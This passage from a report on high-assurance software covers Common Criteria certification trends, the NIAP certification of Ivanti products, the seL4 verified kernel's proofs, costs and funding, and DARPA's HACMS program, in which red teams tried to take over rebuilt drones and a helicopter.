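Most vendors did not seek evaluation in those years. Smith compared evaluated products with those reviewed in security magazines in 2003 and 2004, and estimated that only 3 to 6 percent of the reviewed products had been evaluated. The share was closer to 20 percent for firewalls. He also found that many vendors completed one evaluation and never sought another, while a smaller group made evaluation a routine part of its business.

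### Who holds the high levels

Of the 382 products in jtsec's count for 2024, 125 were certified at EAL5 or above. EAL5 accounted for 20 percent of the total and EAL6 for 13 percent, both above their 2020 to 2024 averages of 18 and 9 percent. EAL7 remains rare, with six certificates in those five years. jtsec's count appears to be the latest detailed breakdown by level.

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 121 of the 125 certificates at EAL5 or above. These countries have long-established industries and laboratories for secure chips. The United States issued 73 certificates, all against protection profiles with no EAL.

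Eighty products used the most common profile, which is for security chips, and another 19 used the profile for electronic passports and similar travel documents. The five manufacturers with the most certificates were NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Thales, which all sell secure chips or cards and together held a third of the total. Of all the certificates that sec-certs classifies, about 33 percent are for chips and smart cards, and less than 4 percent are for operating systems, the products for which the Orange Book was written.

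Smart cards suit high-assurance evaluation unusually well. They do a few fixed jobs with little code, and people don't expect to install new programs on them often. Card makers can also reuse evidence, because a laboratory that evaluates a passport application can rely on the existing certificates for the chip and platform beneath it. They can also spread the expense over many units. If, for example, high assurance adds $2 million to the total cost of a chip that sells 100 million units, each unit costs two cents more.

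### Who requires them

Most of these buyers are institutions that decide which cards people may use. Japan's Digital Agency wrote and sponsored its own profile for the software on national identity cards that handles electronic signatures and authentication. In February, the Japanese certification scheme, JISEC (2026), approved the profile, which requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. European law requires certification for devices that create "qualified" signatures, which have the same legal standing as handwritten ones, and German law requires it for smart-meter gateways. Passport authorities require certified chips in their specifications.

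Payment networks are the main private example. EMVCo, which the major card companies own jointly, runs its own security evaluations of payment chips and cards. Laboratories often do both EMVCo and Common Criteria evaluations, and jtsec's parent company advertises its EMVCo accreditation alongside its Common Criteria work. The networks have good reason to insist on evaluation, since they and their member banks bear much of the cost of fraud, and a flaw in a common chip could force banks to replace millions of cards.

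The chip maker normally pays the laboratory and recovers the money in the price of the chip. Governments and banks therefore pay for the high levels as customers, and pass much of the cost on through passport fees and bank charges. Certification doesn't need a research grant, although public money may have supported some of the underlying technology.

There is therefore a market for some high-assurance products, including chips, which vendors have sold for years. The standard profile for security chips requires at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, yet many makers obtain EAL5 or EAL6, presumably because large customers ask for the higher level or competitors have it.

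The narrower claim that ordinary buyers of general-purpose software do not pay for high assurance still holds. Authorities and payment networks demanded AVA_VAN.5 on cardholders' behalf, and could keep products without it off the market. They also wanted protection for a small device with a stable function, whereas the Orange Book's customers would have had to accept a whole operating system that was awkward to use. The statistics count certificates rather than sales, and include only products whose vendors sought evaluation. Of the 125 products, 75 were at EAL5, which involves no formal proof.

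### The US retreat from assurance levels

In the United States, by contrast, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs from 2013 and moved to protection profiles, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* by the equipment maker Black Box. Each profile lists specific functions and the tests for them. A vendor must conform to the profile exactly and gets no credit for doing more.

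This made evaluations easier to compare and repeat, but it also removed the reward for deeper assurance, at least within the US scheme. In 2014, NIAP announced that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only selected features.

In 2006, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page, they now accept them only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a profile that the members developed together. A French EAL6 certificate may therefore count for no more than EAL2 in the United States. European countries have had separate arrangements for recognizing higher levels, which helps explain why the high-assurance market is concentrated there.

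### Did evaluated products resist attack better?

Critics of the older evaluations had argued that certified products were no more resistant to attack than others. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were regularly publishing flaws in commercial software, and certified products did not fare noticeably better. By 2005, some national certification bodies had also begun to doubt the process.

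Officials offered plausible reasons. In *Evidence Based Approach* (2008), a presentation for the US scheme, Shaun Gilmore complained that vendors kept producing documents solely for the evaluation, often through outside contractors. Such documents could satisfy an evaluator without affecting how anyone built the product. CCN's *Tools & Techniques* (2008), from Spain's national scheme, said that vendors were using new tools to reduce vulnerabilities in their code but usually did not need them to pass the evaluation.

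Others thought the critics went too far. Smith told Jackson that evaluations did produce more secure products, and that the real issue for vendors was whether they got enough for their money. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, a prominent critic, also conceded in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound and somewhat beneficial, but he did not consider it cost-effective. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software.

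GAO found that NIAP had never measured its own effectiveness, so there was no data to settle the dispute. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which ones vendors had fixed, but nondisclosure agreements kept NIAP from collecting the figures. The critics also rely mostly on experience with ordinary software at EAL4 or below. That experience is weaker evidence about chips at AVA_VAN.5, where evaluators attempt difficult attacks.

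Even those chips have failed. In 2017, researchers discovered that a widely used Infineon software library generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a security token by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. The flaw was in another Infineon library and, by Roche's count, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations. Most attackers could not have used his attack, because it required possession of the token and specialized equipment, but AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to cover attackers who have both.

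### What the Ivanti case revealed

The newer US approach also has problems. On February 23, 2024, NIAP certified two Ivanti products, one of which lets staff connect to an office network remotely. Attackers had been exploiting flaws in both for weeks. The DoD Office of Inspector General reconstructed what happened.

The laboratory had searched for known vulnerabilities in October 2023 and finished its reports in December. In January, Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws that let attackers bypass login controls and steal credentials. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to act immediately, and the NSA issued its own emergency directive. On February 6, after NIAP alerted the laboratory, its staff searched again and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later, Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw, and it then released replacement patches because attacks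 were continuing. NIAP officials said they did not know about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches when they approved the products.

NIAP did not require a final search before certification or require laboratories to test a product's core features, and it did not clearly tell buyers which features nobody had tested. The inspector general's staff raised the problem in May 2024, but the products were still on the approved list in July 2025. NSA officials said NIAP lacked a policy for removing them, although NIAP's manual provides for withdrawing a certificate when a product no longer meets its criteria.

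NIAP has since become stricter about scope. According to *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, by the evaluation company atsec, NIAP now expects evaluations to cover the primary purpose for which a vendor markets its product. If a product connects wirelessly, for example, officials may ask why the vendor left out the wireless profile.

### Who pays the laboratory

Commercial laboratories added evaluation capacity, but unlike the Orange Book's government evaluators, they depend on the companies whose products they judge. The vendor chooses the laboratory, helps set the scope and, according to GAO, negotiates the price. A laboratory known for finding awkward problems may lose business to a more accommodating one.

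Several checks limit this. US laboratories must be accredited and are reviewed annually, and NIAP validates every result. But validation requires enough experts. NIAP lost about ten validators in the 2005 fiscal year, when its workload was growing, and new ones took one to two years to train. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), from a government-commissioned review, included abolishing NIAP among its six options.

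The Ivanti case shows how much can go wrong when the vendor helps choose what gets tested, even if everyone follows the procedure. It does not show that the laboratory was lenient with its client, since the inspector general blamed NIAP's rules and the laboratory retested when asked. Payment networks and passport authorities are in a stronger position because they can write the requirements themselves and refuse a product that passed too easily.

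### The European scheme since 2025

On February 27, 2025, the European Union began operating its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which is replacing the national ones. It has two levels, "substantial," which covers AVA_VAN components 1 and 2, and "high," which covers components 3 to 5. The levels therefore differ mainly in the strength of the attacker rather than the amount of design documentation. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities after certification, and the authorities can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

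The EUCC allows private companies to issue certificates as well as test products. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the company's certification body may issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4. That body has also approved two of atsec's own laboratories, which were still completing their accreditation. National authorities supervise both roles, but a corporate group that does both needs more supervision than one that only tests.

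It is still unclear whether the EUCC has increased demand for the high levels. The summary of a September 2026 conference talk, ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), treats its effect on certification volumes as an open question. The summary also says manufacturers are prioritizing the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for most products with digital components. Manufacturers must comply with it to sell in the EU, while EUCC certification is generally voluntary, so the law may draw money away from deeper evaluations that no customer or regulator requires.

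## What has been proved about seL4, at what cost, and who paid?

In July 2009, researchers at NICTA, a government-funded Australian institute, finished a machine-checked proof covering the C code of seL4, a general-purpose operating-system kernel. The proof went beyond what EAL7 requires. Public agencies have paid for much of the proof work since then, and seL4 now runs in national security systems and mass-produced cars.

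### A kernel small enough to prove

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges, so a mistake in it can compromise everything else on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly in 2009. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does little more than keep programs apart, pass messages between them and share out processor time. It leaves out almost all device drivers.

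Programs access objects through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and specifies what its holder may do with it. A program's capabilities make up its row in Anderson's table of permissions.

The team designed the kernel and the proof together. Operating-system developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is relatively easy to reason about mathematically, and the proof team imported it into their tools. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast. They avoided features of C that would have complicated the proof and switched off interrupts during most kernel operations so that the proof team did not have to consider several things happening at once.

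Keeping the kernel small was essential. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, reports in the overview *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times larger would take a hundred times the work. Most of any practical system therefore has to remain unverified, and the kernel is meant to confine it.

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a device that connects one terminal to either a secret or a top-secret network and must not let data pass between them. A copy of Linux, with about a million lines of code, routes the traffic. When the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines destroys that copy, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy that can reach only the other network. The manager is the only program on top of the kernel that has to be trustworthy. An attacker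 who completely controlled Linux would still have no way to carry data across. When the paper was written, Klein's team had not yet formally connected its security analysis to the detailed design.

### What it means for code to refine a specification

The 2009 proof established *functional correctness*, which means that the kernel does only what its specification allows. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each operation does. An executable specification states how, with definite algorithms and data structures. The C code is what people compile and run. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, the team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that it does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines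 the abstract specification.

The system call "yield," for example, lets a program give up its turn on the processor. Suppose that programs A and B are ready to run at high priority, C is ready at low priority, and D is waiting for a message. When A yields, the kernel has to decide which program runs next.

- The abstract specification in the 2009 proof allows any program that is ready, or an idle program that does nothing. The permitted choices are A, B, C and idle.
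- The executable specification keeps a queue for each priority level. A goes to the back of the high-priority queue, and B, now at the front, runs next.
- The C code looks up the same queue in an array, follows a pointer to the first entry and switches to B.

B is one of the permitted choices, so the code complies with the specification in this case. If a programmer had forgotten to remove D from its queue when D began waiting, the C code might choose D. The specification does not permit that choice, so the proof would fail.

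To rule out such errors, the team had to prove that the queues always agree with what the programs are doing. Verification engineers call such a property an invariant. Every kernel operation must preserve it, even those unrelated to scheduling, because a stray write to memory could corrupt a queue. According to the *seL4* paper, the team proved about 80 invariants specific to the kernel, and invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement proof.

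The general condition uses a relation R that matches each state of the code, s, with a state of the specification, σ:

If R(σ, s) holds and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

In the example, s is the state just before A yields, s′ is the state with B running, and σ′ is the specification's version of that outcome. If the two descriptions match at the start, the condition keeps them matched after any number of steps. Those steps include the actions of user programs, which in the model can make any change to any memory they can reach. The proof therefore covers the malicious user Anderson's panel had in mind.

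The proof also rules out whole classes of programming error in the verified code, including buffer overflows like the one in fingerd. In the example, however, running C ahead of B would also have satisfied the abstract specification, because only the executable specification contained the rule about priorities.

### Down to the binary and up to security

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. But the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that one version of the widely used GCC compiler mistranslated the yield call on RISC-V processors. After the 2009 proof, the team developed tools to prove that the compiled kernel matches the verified C code, so for some versions of seL4 nobody has to trust the compiler. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that a compiler error would normally make this check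 fail, and engineers would then fix or avoid the error.

Correct code can still implement an insecure design, so the team proved three security properties of the abstract specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the code. *Integrity* means a program cannot change data without permission. *Availability* means a program cannot take away another program's resources without permission. *Confidentiality* means a program cannot learn another program's data without permission, either by reading the data or by inferring them from traces in stored state, as with the covert channels in early multilevel systems.

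Code can refine a specification that preserves confidentiality and still leak secrets. In the yield example, the abstract specification lets the kernel run either B or C. If the code ran B whenever some secret bit was 1 and C whenever it was 0, it would still refine the specification, but anyone who could see which program ran would learn the bit. A proof of confidentiality has to rule out choices that depend on secrets.

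The security theorems also depend on how engineers set up the system. Programs that should be isolated must not hold capabilities to write to each other's memory. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. For one version of seL4, the team has verified a start-up program that reads a description of which programs may access what and configures the system to match.

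### What the proofs leave out

All the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as documented. They also assume the correctness of the code that starts the kernel, the assembly code that switches between programs, and the operations that manage the processor's caches. None of the verified versions accounts for the hardware that controls which memory a device may access, and all of them use a single processor core.

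The confidentiality proof does not rule out timing channels, because the model of the processor does not represent time. For example, a program could fill the processor's cache with its own data, let another program run, and then measure which of its data had become slow to read. That would reveal something about the memory the other program had used. Heiser reports that research on preventing such leaks is under way.

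The seL4 Foundation, which steers the kernel's development, reports in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found defects in every class of unverified code over the same period. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, so it is not neutral, but the code and proofs are public and its release notes describe serious failures in detail.

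One such failure came to light in July 2026. A program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The flaw, which the Foundation rated critical, was in every earlier release. It affected even verified 32-bit Arm versions, because the proof relied on the assumption that the kernel used cache operations correctly. The theorem, given that assumption, was still true. The release that fixed this flaw also fixed one in an unverified version for Intel-type processors that let an attacker run code inside the kernel.

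A later release in 2026 fixed more problems outside the scope of the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of them. This pattern is good evidence for the proofs, since the verified and unverified code are in the same kernel and come from the same community. The comparison is imperfect because the unverified code includes some of the hardest parts to get right, such as support for multiple cores.

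### Which versions have which proofs

Each proof applies to a particular configuration of the kernel on a particular type of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two proofs that Proofcraft (2026) announced in June and August. Leaders of the verification team founded Proofcraft.

| Version | What engineers have proved |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, compiled code, system set-up |
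| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V with mixed-criticality scheduling | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Intel-type (x86) | Functional correctness, without the optimized "fast path" for messages |

*TS News* (2021), from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, also reported a proof, not on the Foundation's list, about the compiled code for RISC-V. Mixed-criticality scheduling strictly limits each program's processor time so that, for example, less important software in a car cannot delay a safety function. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for this scheduling on RISC-V on June 29, 2026, and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on August 21.

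### What the proof cost

In its *Proof Statistics*, Trustworthy Systems puts the total effort at about 25 person-years and estimates that a repeat would take less than 10. According to the *seL4* paper, designing and writing the kernel took about 2.5 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, about 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein's total of 25 also includes exploratory work that the team did not use.

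The published costs per line of code range from $200 to $700. Klein gives three of these figures. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper by NICTA researchers and the defense contractor General Dynamics, gives two more. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a post on a seL4 team blog, gives another.

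| Cost per line | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | All 25 person-years | Klein |
| $440 | $362 for the correctness proof and $78 for the security proofs | Potts and colleagues |
| Under $400 | Design, code and correctness proof, without one-off tools | microkerneldude |
| Under $350 | About 12 person-years spent on verifying the kernel itself | Klein |
| About $230 | A repeat by the same team | Klein |
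| About $200 | A repeat at half the original cost | Potts and colleagues |

The figures are fairly consistent, given that they count different things. At $700 a line, 8,700 lines cost about $6.1 million, or $244,000 per person-year. At that rate, 12 person-years come to $336 a line and 8 person-years to $224, close to Klein's other two figures. All of these figures predate AI systems that can write machine-checked proofs.

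The proof of seL4 itself took more than four times as much work as designing and writing the kernel. On LOCK, formal work added only 58 percent, but it did not include a proof about the code.

The seL4 team verified 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. At 220 working days a year, 11 person-years comes to about three lines per person per day, within the range of two to six that MacKenzie and Pottinger cite from an early project. The comparison is loose because the two projects proved different things, but it suggests that the breakthrough came less from faster work than from a small kernel, better tools and a funder willing to pay for years of slow work.

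The proof work also improved the kernel. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main effort to verify it began, and the proof team found another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable. The earlier proof about the design had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them related to bugs.

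### The comparison with $1,000 a line

The seL4 team compares its costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at EAL6. At that price, a kernel the size of seL4 would cost $8.7 million and come with weaker evidence.

The rule of thumb has little evidence behind it. microkerneldude traces the figure to Green Hills, a vendor that estimated the cost of its own high-assurance microkernel around 2006. That estimate covered everything from design to certification, but the seL4 figures exclude certification. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair" for this reason and because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties rather than full functional correctness. But he argues that verification is the most expensive part of certification and that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a specific security property.

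The comparison makes it plausible that proving the code of a small kernel costs no more than traditional high assurance. It gives little indication of how much a buyer would save, because $700 plus the cost of certification might come close to $1,000.

The team's estimates of the premium over ordinary software vary even more. Potts and colleagues thought repeating the work would cost about as much as building similar low-assurance software. General Dynamics was then planning products based on seL4, so it had a reason to be optimistic. microkerneldude puts the cost at two to three times that of ordinary software, and Klein and colleagues put it at about five times that of good-quality embedded software.

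### Keeping the proofs up to date

The proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015. By 2025 they had well over a million, most of them written by hand, according to the National Academies. They grew because the team added security properties, processors and features. A computer can recheck all the proofs after each change to the kernel, so engineers find out quickly if they have broken one, but somebody then has to repair it.

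The *seL4* paper describes how much the effort of repairing the proof after a code change can vary. One new system call, which combined a short sequence of existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change, which let one program call another and get a reply more efficiently, affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

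Analyses of the kernel can lapse without upkeep. In 2011, researchers calculated a reliable upper limit on the kernel's response time, which matters for systems such as flight controls. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that this analysis became unusable around 2017 because nobody was maintaining the software tool behind it and researchers no longer had processor timing data they could trust. Researchers revived the analysis for RISC-V only in 2026.

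New hardware also adds verification work. The Foundation says verification still takes longer than software development, so seL4 runs on many more processors and boards than the proofs cover. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) describes work under DARPA's PROVERS program to extend the proofs to many more of these platforms.

### From one government funder to many

The Australian communications department and the Australian Research Council funded NICTA. NICTA later became part of CSIRO, the national science agency, and the seL4 group moved with it. The US Defense Department paid for much of the work of applying seL4, above all through HACMS, a program in which the kernel ran on drones and a helicopter. NICTA's partner General Dynamics had bought Open Kernel Labs, a company that sold a related kernel. seL4's code and proofs became open source in July 2014.

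In April 2020, CSIRO announced the seL4 Foundation, an independent body to fund and steer the kernel's future (CSIRO, *seL4 developers create open source foundation*, 2020). The next year, CSIRO decided to drop the research group. The group continued at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), while leaders of the verification work founded Proofcraft.

After that, funding for the proofs came piecemeal. In 2022, Proofcraft had money for the first stage of the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm, but still needed funding for both refinement proofs and the security proofs. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre has since supported this work. Proofcraft completed the proof of functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in 2026. The first 32-bit Arm version got its confidentiality proof in 2013.

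The proof for mixed-criticality scheduling had even more varied backers. The seL4 Foundation paid for the start of the proof about the C code. Its *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a member company, XCalibyte, then paid for the next step. In it, the Foundation also asks for more money to finish. DARPA's PROVERS program is now funding the extension to 64-bit Arm.

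The Foundation has had little money. In *The seL4 Report*, Heiser (2022) compared three budgets for that year. The Foundation's was 4 percent of the combined total, the UNSW group's was 14 percent, and that of an emerging consortium of car companies was 82 percent. He wrote that defense and industry projects outside his view were probably much larger than all three. The Foundation's news for 2026 lists sponsors of its annual conference and new members, including the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and the US defense nonprofit Riverside Research, but gives no amounts.

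Companies have thus been more willing to pay for products built on seL4 than for the proofs that distinguish it from other kernels. This is understandable, because the proofs are free to everyone once they exist. A public funder who pays for the first proof should therefore expect requests to pay for later ones.

### Who uses seL4

Heiser reports that seL4 is used in national security systems and in an aircraft-to-ground voice system. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built an operating system for satellites on it. The largest civilian use he describes is in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. According to a 2023 announcement by Trustworthy Systems, NIO also helps fund Lions OS, a system from the UNSW group that adds drivers and other basic services to the kernel. Neutrality, which joined the Foundation in 2026, is building a cloud hosting platform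 on seL4 to keep customers' workloads apart.

Adoption has been slow since seL4 became open source in 2014. Heiser attributes this partly to how little the kernel provides, and calls it "the assembly language of OSes." Designing a good system on top of it takes rare expertise, and most successful users so far either worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several UNSW graduates. Lions OS and similar systems should make this easier, but the code they add is mostly unproved. Customers who want the full guarantees must also use a verified configuration, which for now means running the kernel on a single core.

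## What did DARPA's HACMS program show?

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a DARPA research program that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt vehicles with seL4 and other formally verified software. A red team easily took over the original vehicles but failed to break into the rebuilt ones. HACMS is therefore the strongest evidence for premise 3 of the argument, that publicly funded high-assurance software resisted attackers.

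### The vehicles, the attackers and the money

DARPA's solicitation, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), called for a "clean-slate" approach in which tools would generate much of the code from formal specifications. *The HACMS program* (2017), by the program's three successive managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, reports that teams had vehicles in pairs. Everyone on the program could study and modify the first vehicle in each pair, but the second was proprietary and open only to people with ties to its maker.

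The air team's open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter, and its proprietary one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. Other teams worked on a car and an unmanned ground vehicle.

The researchers assumed that attackers could know everything about a vehicle, including its design documents and source code, but had no physical access to it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once. The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

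DARPA's budget documents list about $107 million for HACMS from fiscal year 2012 through 2016. The program received $8.3 million in 2012 and $16.1 million in 2013, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists $23.9 million for 2014, $24 million for 2015 and a request for $34.5 million for 2016. The final total could differ, because the 2016 figure is a request and the program continued into 2017.

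The air team's project, called SMACCM, received $18 million over four and a half years, about a sixth of that sum. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led it. Its partners were Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian group that created seL4.

By Klein's highest estimate, seL4 and its proofs had cost about $6 million. Developing tools to build whole vehicles around such components, then building and testing the vehicles, cost many times more.

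### The first attacks

The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, disabled its response to the operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then took control of the quadcopter. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably worried more about operators losing control than about someone else taking over.

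Boeing's engineers believed the Little Bird, a military helicopter, was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised it within an hour. The weaknesses were configuration mistakes and memory errors involving components from other suppliers. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

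### Rebuilding the mission computer

The Little Bird had two main computers. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the aircraft's movement. The mission computer communicated with the ground station, ran the camera and passed instructions to the flight computer. The mission computer's software was a single application of about 87,000 lines running on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest.

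Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe a simplified version of the rebuilding in four steps.

1. Engineers put the whole system, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer in which another operating system can run. This step adds no security, because everything is still in one compartment.
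2. They split the system into separate compartments for ground communication, the camera and the network connection. They allowed only the few channels between compartments that the system needed.
3. They replaced the most critical compartment with small programs that run directly on seL4 and handle communication, encryption and mission management. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own compartment.
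4. They assessed the security of the whole system from what each compartment could do and which others it could reach.

The quadcopter's mission computer eventually had the same basic division, with security-critical code running in one partition and the camera software running on Linux in another.

An attacker who controls the quadcopter's camera software might want to redirect the aircraft. The attacker cannot send a command directly to the flight computer, because the camera's partition has no capability for that connection. Stealing the key that authenticates commands from the ground would also fail, because the partition cannot read the memory that holds it. The remaining route is to send a forged command to the encryption program, which is connected to the flight computer but forwards only commands that carry valid authentication.

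Klein and colleagues call this *architecture-level enforcement*. The security property follows from which parts can communicate and from a few small programs behaving correctly, so nobody has to prove anything about Linux or the camera software. But the argument fails if the kernel does not keep the compartments apart, which is why the proofs about seL4 matter.

Isolation prevents a compromised part of the system from taking over its neighbors, but the attacker can still use that part to send them false image data. On the Little Bird, the mission-management program uses such data for navigation, so it has to check what it receives.

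### What the team rewrote and what it proved

DARPA reports that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods." Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language that Galois designed for the project. Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause most memory errors. For example, arrays have a fixed length and programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. An attack like the one on fingerd would not work against such code. But DARPA's figure does not mean that the team proved 80,000 lines correct in the way that seL4 is proved correct. A flight controller written in Ivory could still turn left when it should turn right, because the language's rules do not specify what the program should do.

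For the first rebuilt quadcopter, the team proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is free of memory errors.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The third property is needed because a quadcopter that ignored all messages would satisfy the second. The third covers only messages that arrive, because software cannot stop an attacker from jamming the radio.

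The team also used a tool called AGREE to analyze larger designs. Engineers give each component a contract, which specifies what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. AGREE then checks whether these guarantees together imply the property the engineers want for the whole system. On the Little Bird, several ground stations could have different levels of authority, so that one might control only the camera while another set the route. The team used AGREE to verify that the helicopter would not carry out a command from a station that lacked the authority to give it. The result depends on each component meeting its contract, which engineers had to establish separately, sometimes only by testing.

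A running system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could open a path between compartments. The team therefore generated the configuration automatically from the architecture. The seL4 researchers developed proofs that the generated configuration matches the intended design. When Klein and colleagues wrote, some steps had not yet been formally proved. The proof for the start-up program that sets up the system covered a detailed model of that program rather than its code, and the argument from the architecture to the security of the whole vehicle was informal.

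The table shows how uneven the assurance was on the rebuilt Little Bird, and why the team accepted this.

| Part | Assurance | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proved correct | Control the whole mission computer |
| Encryption and mission management | Written in Ivory | Send commands to the flight computer |
| Network software | Carefully written C | Inject or alter traffic, but not forge a valid command |
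| Camera software and Linux | None, and assumed hostile | Disable the camera or send false images |
| Flight computer's operating system | Ordinary commercial product | Crash the helicopter, but only after getting past the mission computer |

The team would have preferred a verified operating system on the flight computer, but the Little Bird's hardware required the commercial one.

### Three more rounds of attack

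HACMS had three 18-month phases, and a red team assessed the vehicles again after each. After the first phase, the red team was given six weeks, the source code and all the design documents and told to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, but it failed. A penetration tester at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet." The rebuilt quadcopter did slightly less than the original, with only about 80 percent of the satellite-navigation functions.

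After the second phase, DARPA gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition on both aircraft, so it could run any code it wanted there. This simulated an attacker who had already broken into the camera software. Six weeks later, the red team had found no way to escape the partition or disrupt the flight. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

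This round is the most informative of the three because DARPA gave the red team initial access, which tested the claim that the design depended on. When a red team cannot get in, the designers learn little about what would happen if an attacker did.

In the third phase, the teams added protection against insiders and suppliers. One addition was a geofence, a small program that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, under attack from two sources. A compromised USB device, of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in, tried to spread a virus through the mission computer. Malicious camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed to affect the flight, and the pilot did not touch the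 controls. (DARPA's account has two test pilots on board.)

The flight adds little evidence of security beyond the six-week assessments, because the red team could search freely for the worst case in those assessments, while the attacks in the air appear to have been specific scenarios chosen beforehand. DARPA emphasizes that it was willing to risk the pilots' lives, which is good evidence of the team's confidence. The flight also confirmed that the new software was fast enough to fly a real aircraft.

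In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team judged that the vehicles could resist most kinds of attack with a resilience "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems." The team found no memory corruption and no isolation failures in the final verified components.

### What the architecture could not enforce

Klein and colleagues say the method works when the desired property follows from the separation of components plus a few small trusted programs. It is less useful if the architecture changes while the system is running, or if security depends on the detailed behavior of many components or very large ones. The method is suited to showing that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer, but not that the camera software correctly identifies a person, because no arrangement of compartments can make an unreliable program give the right answer.

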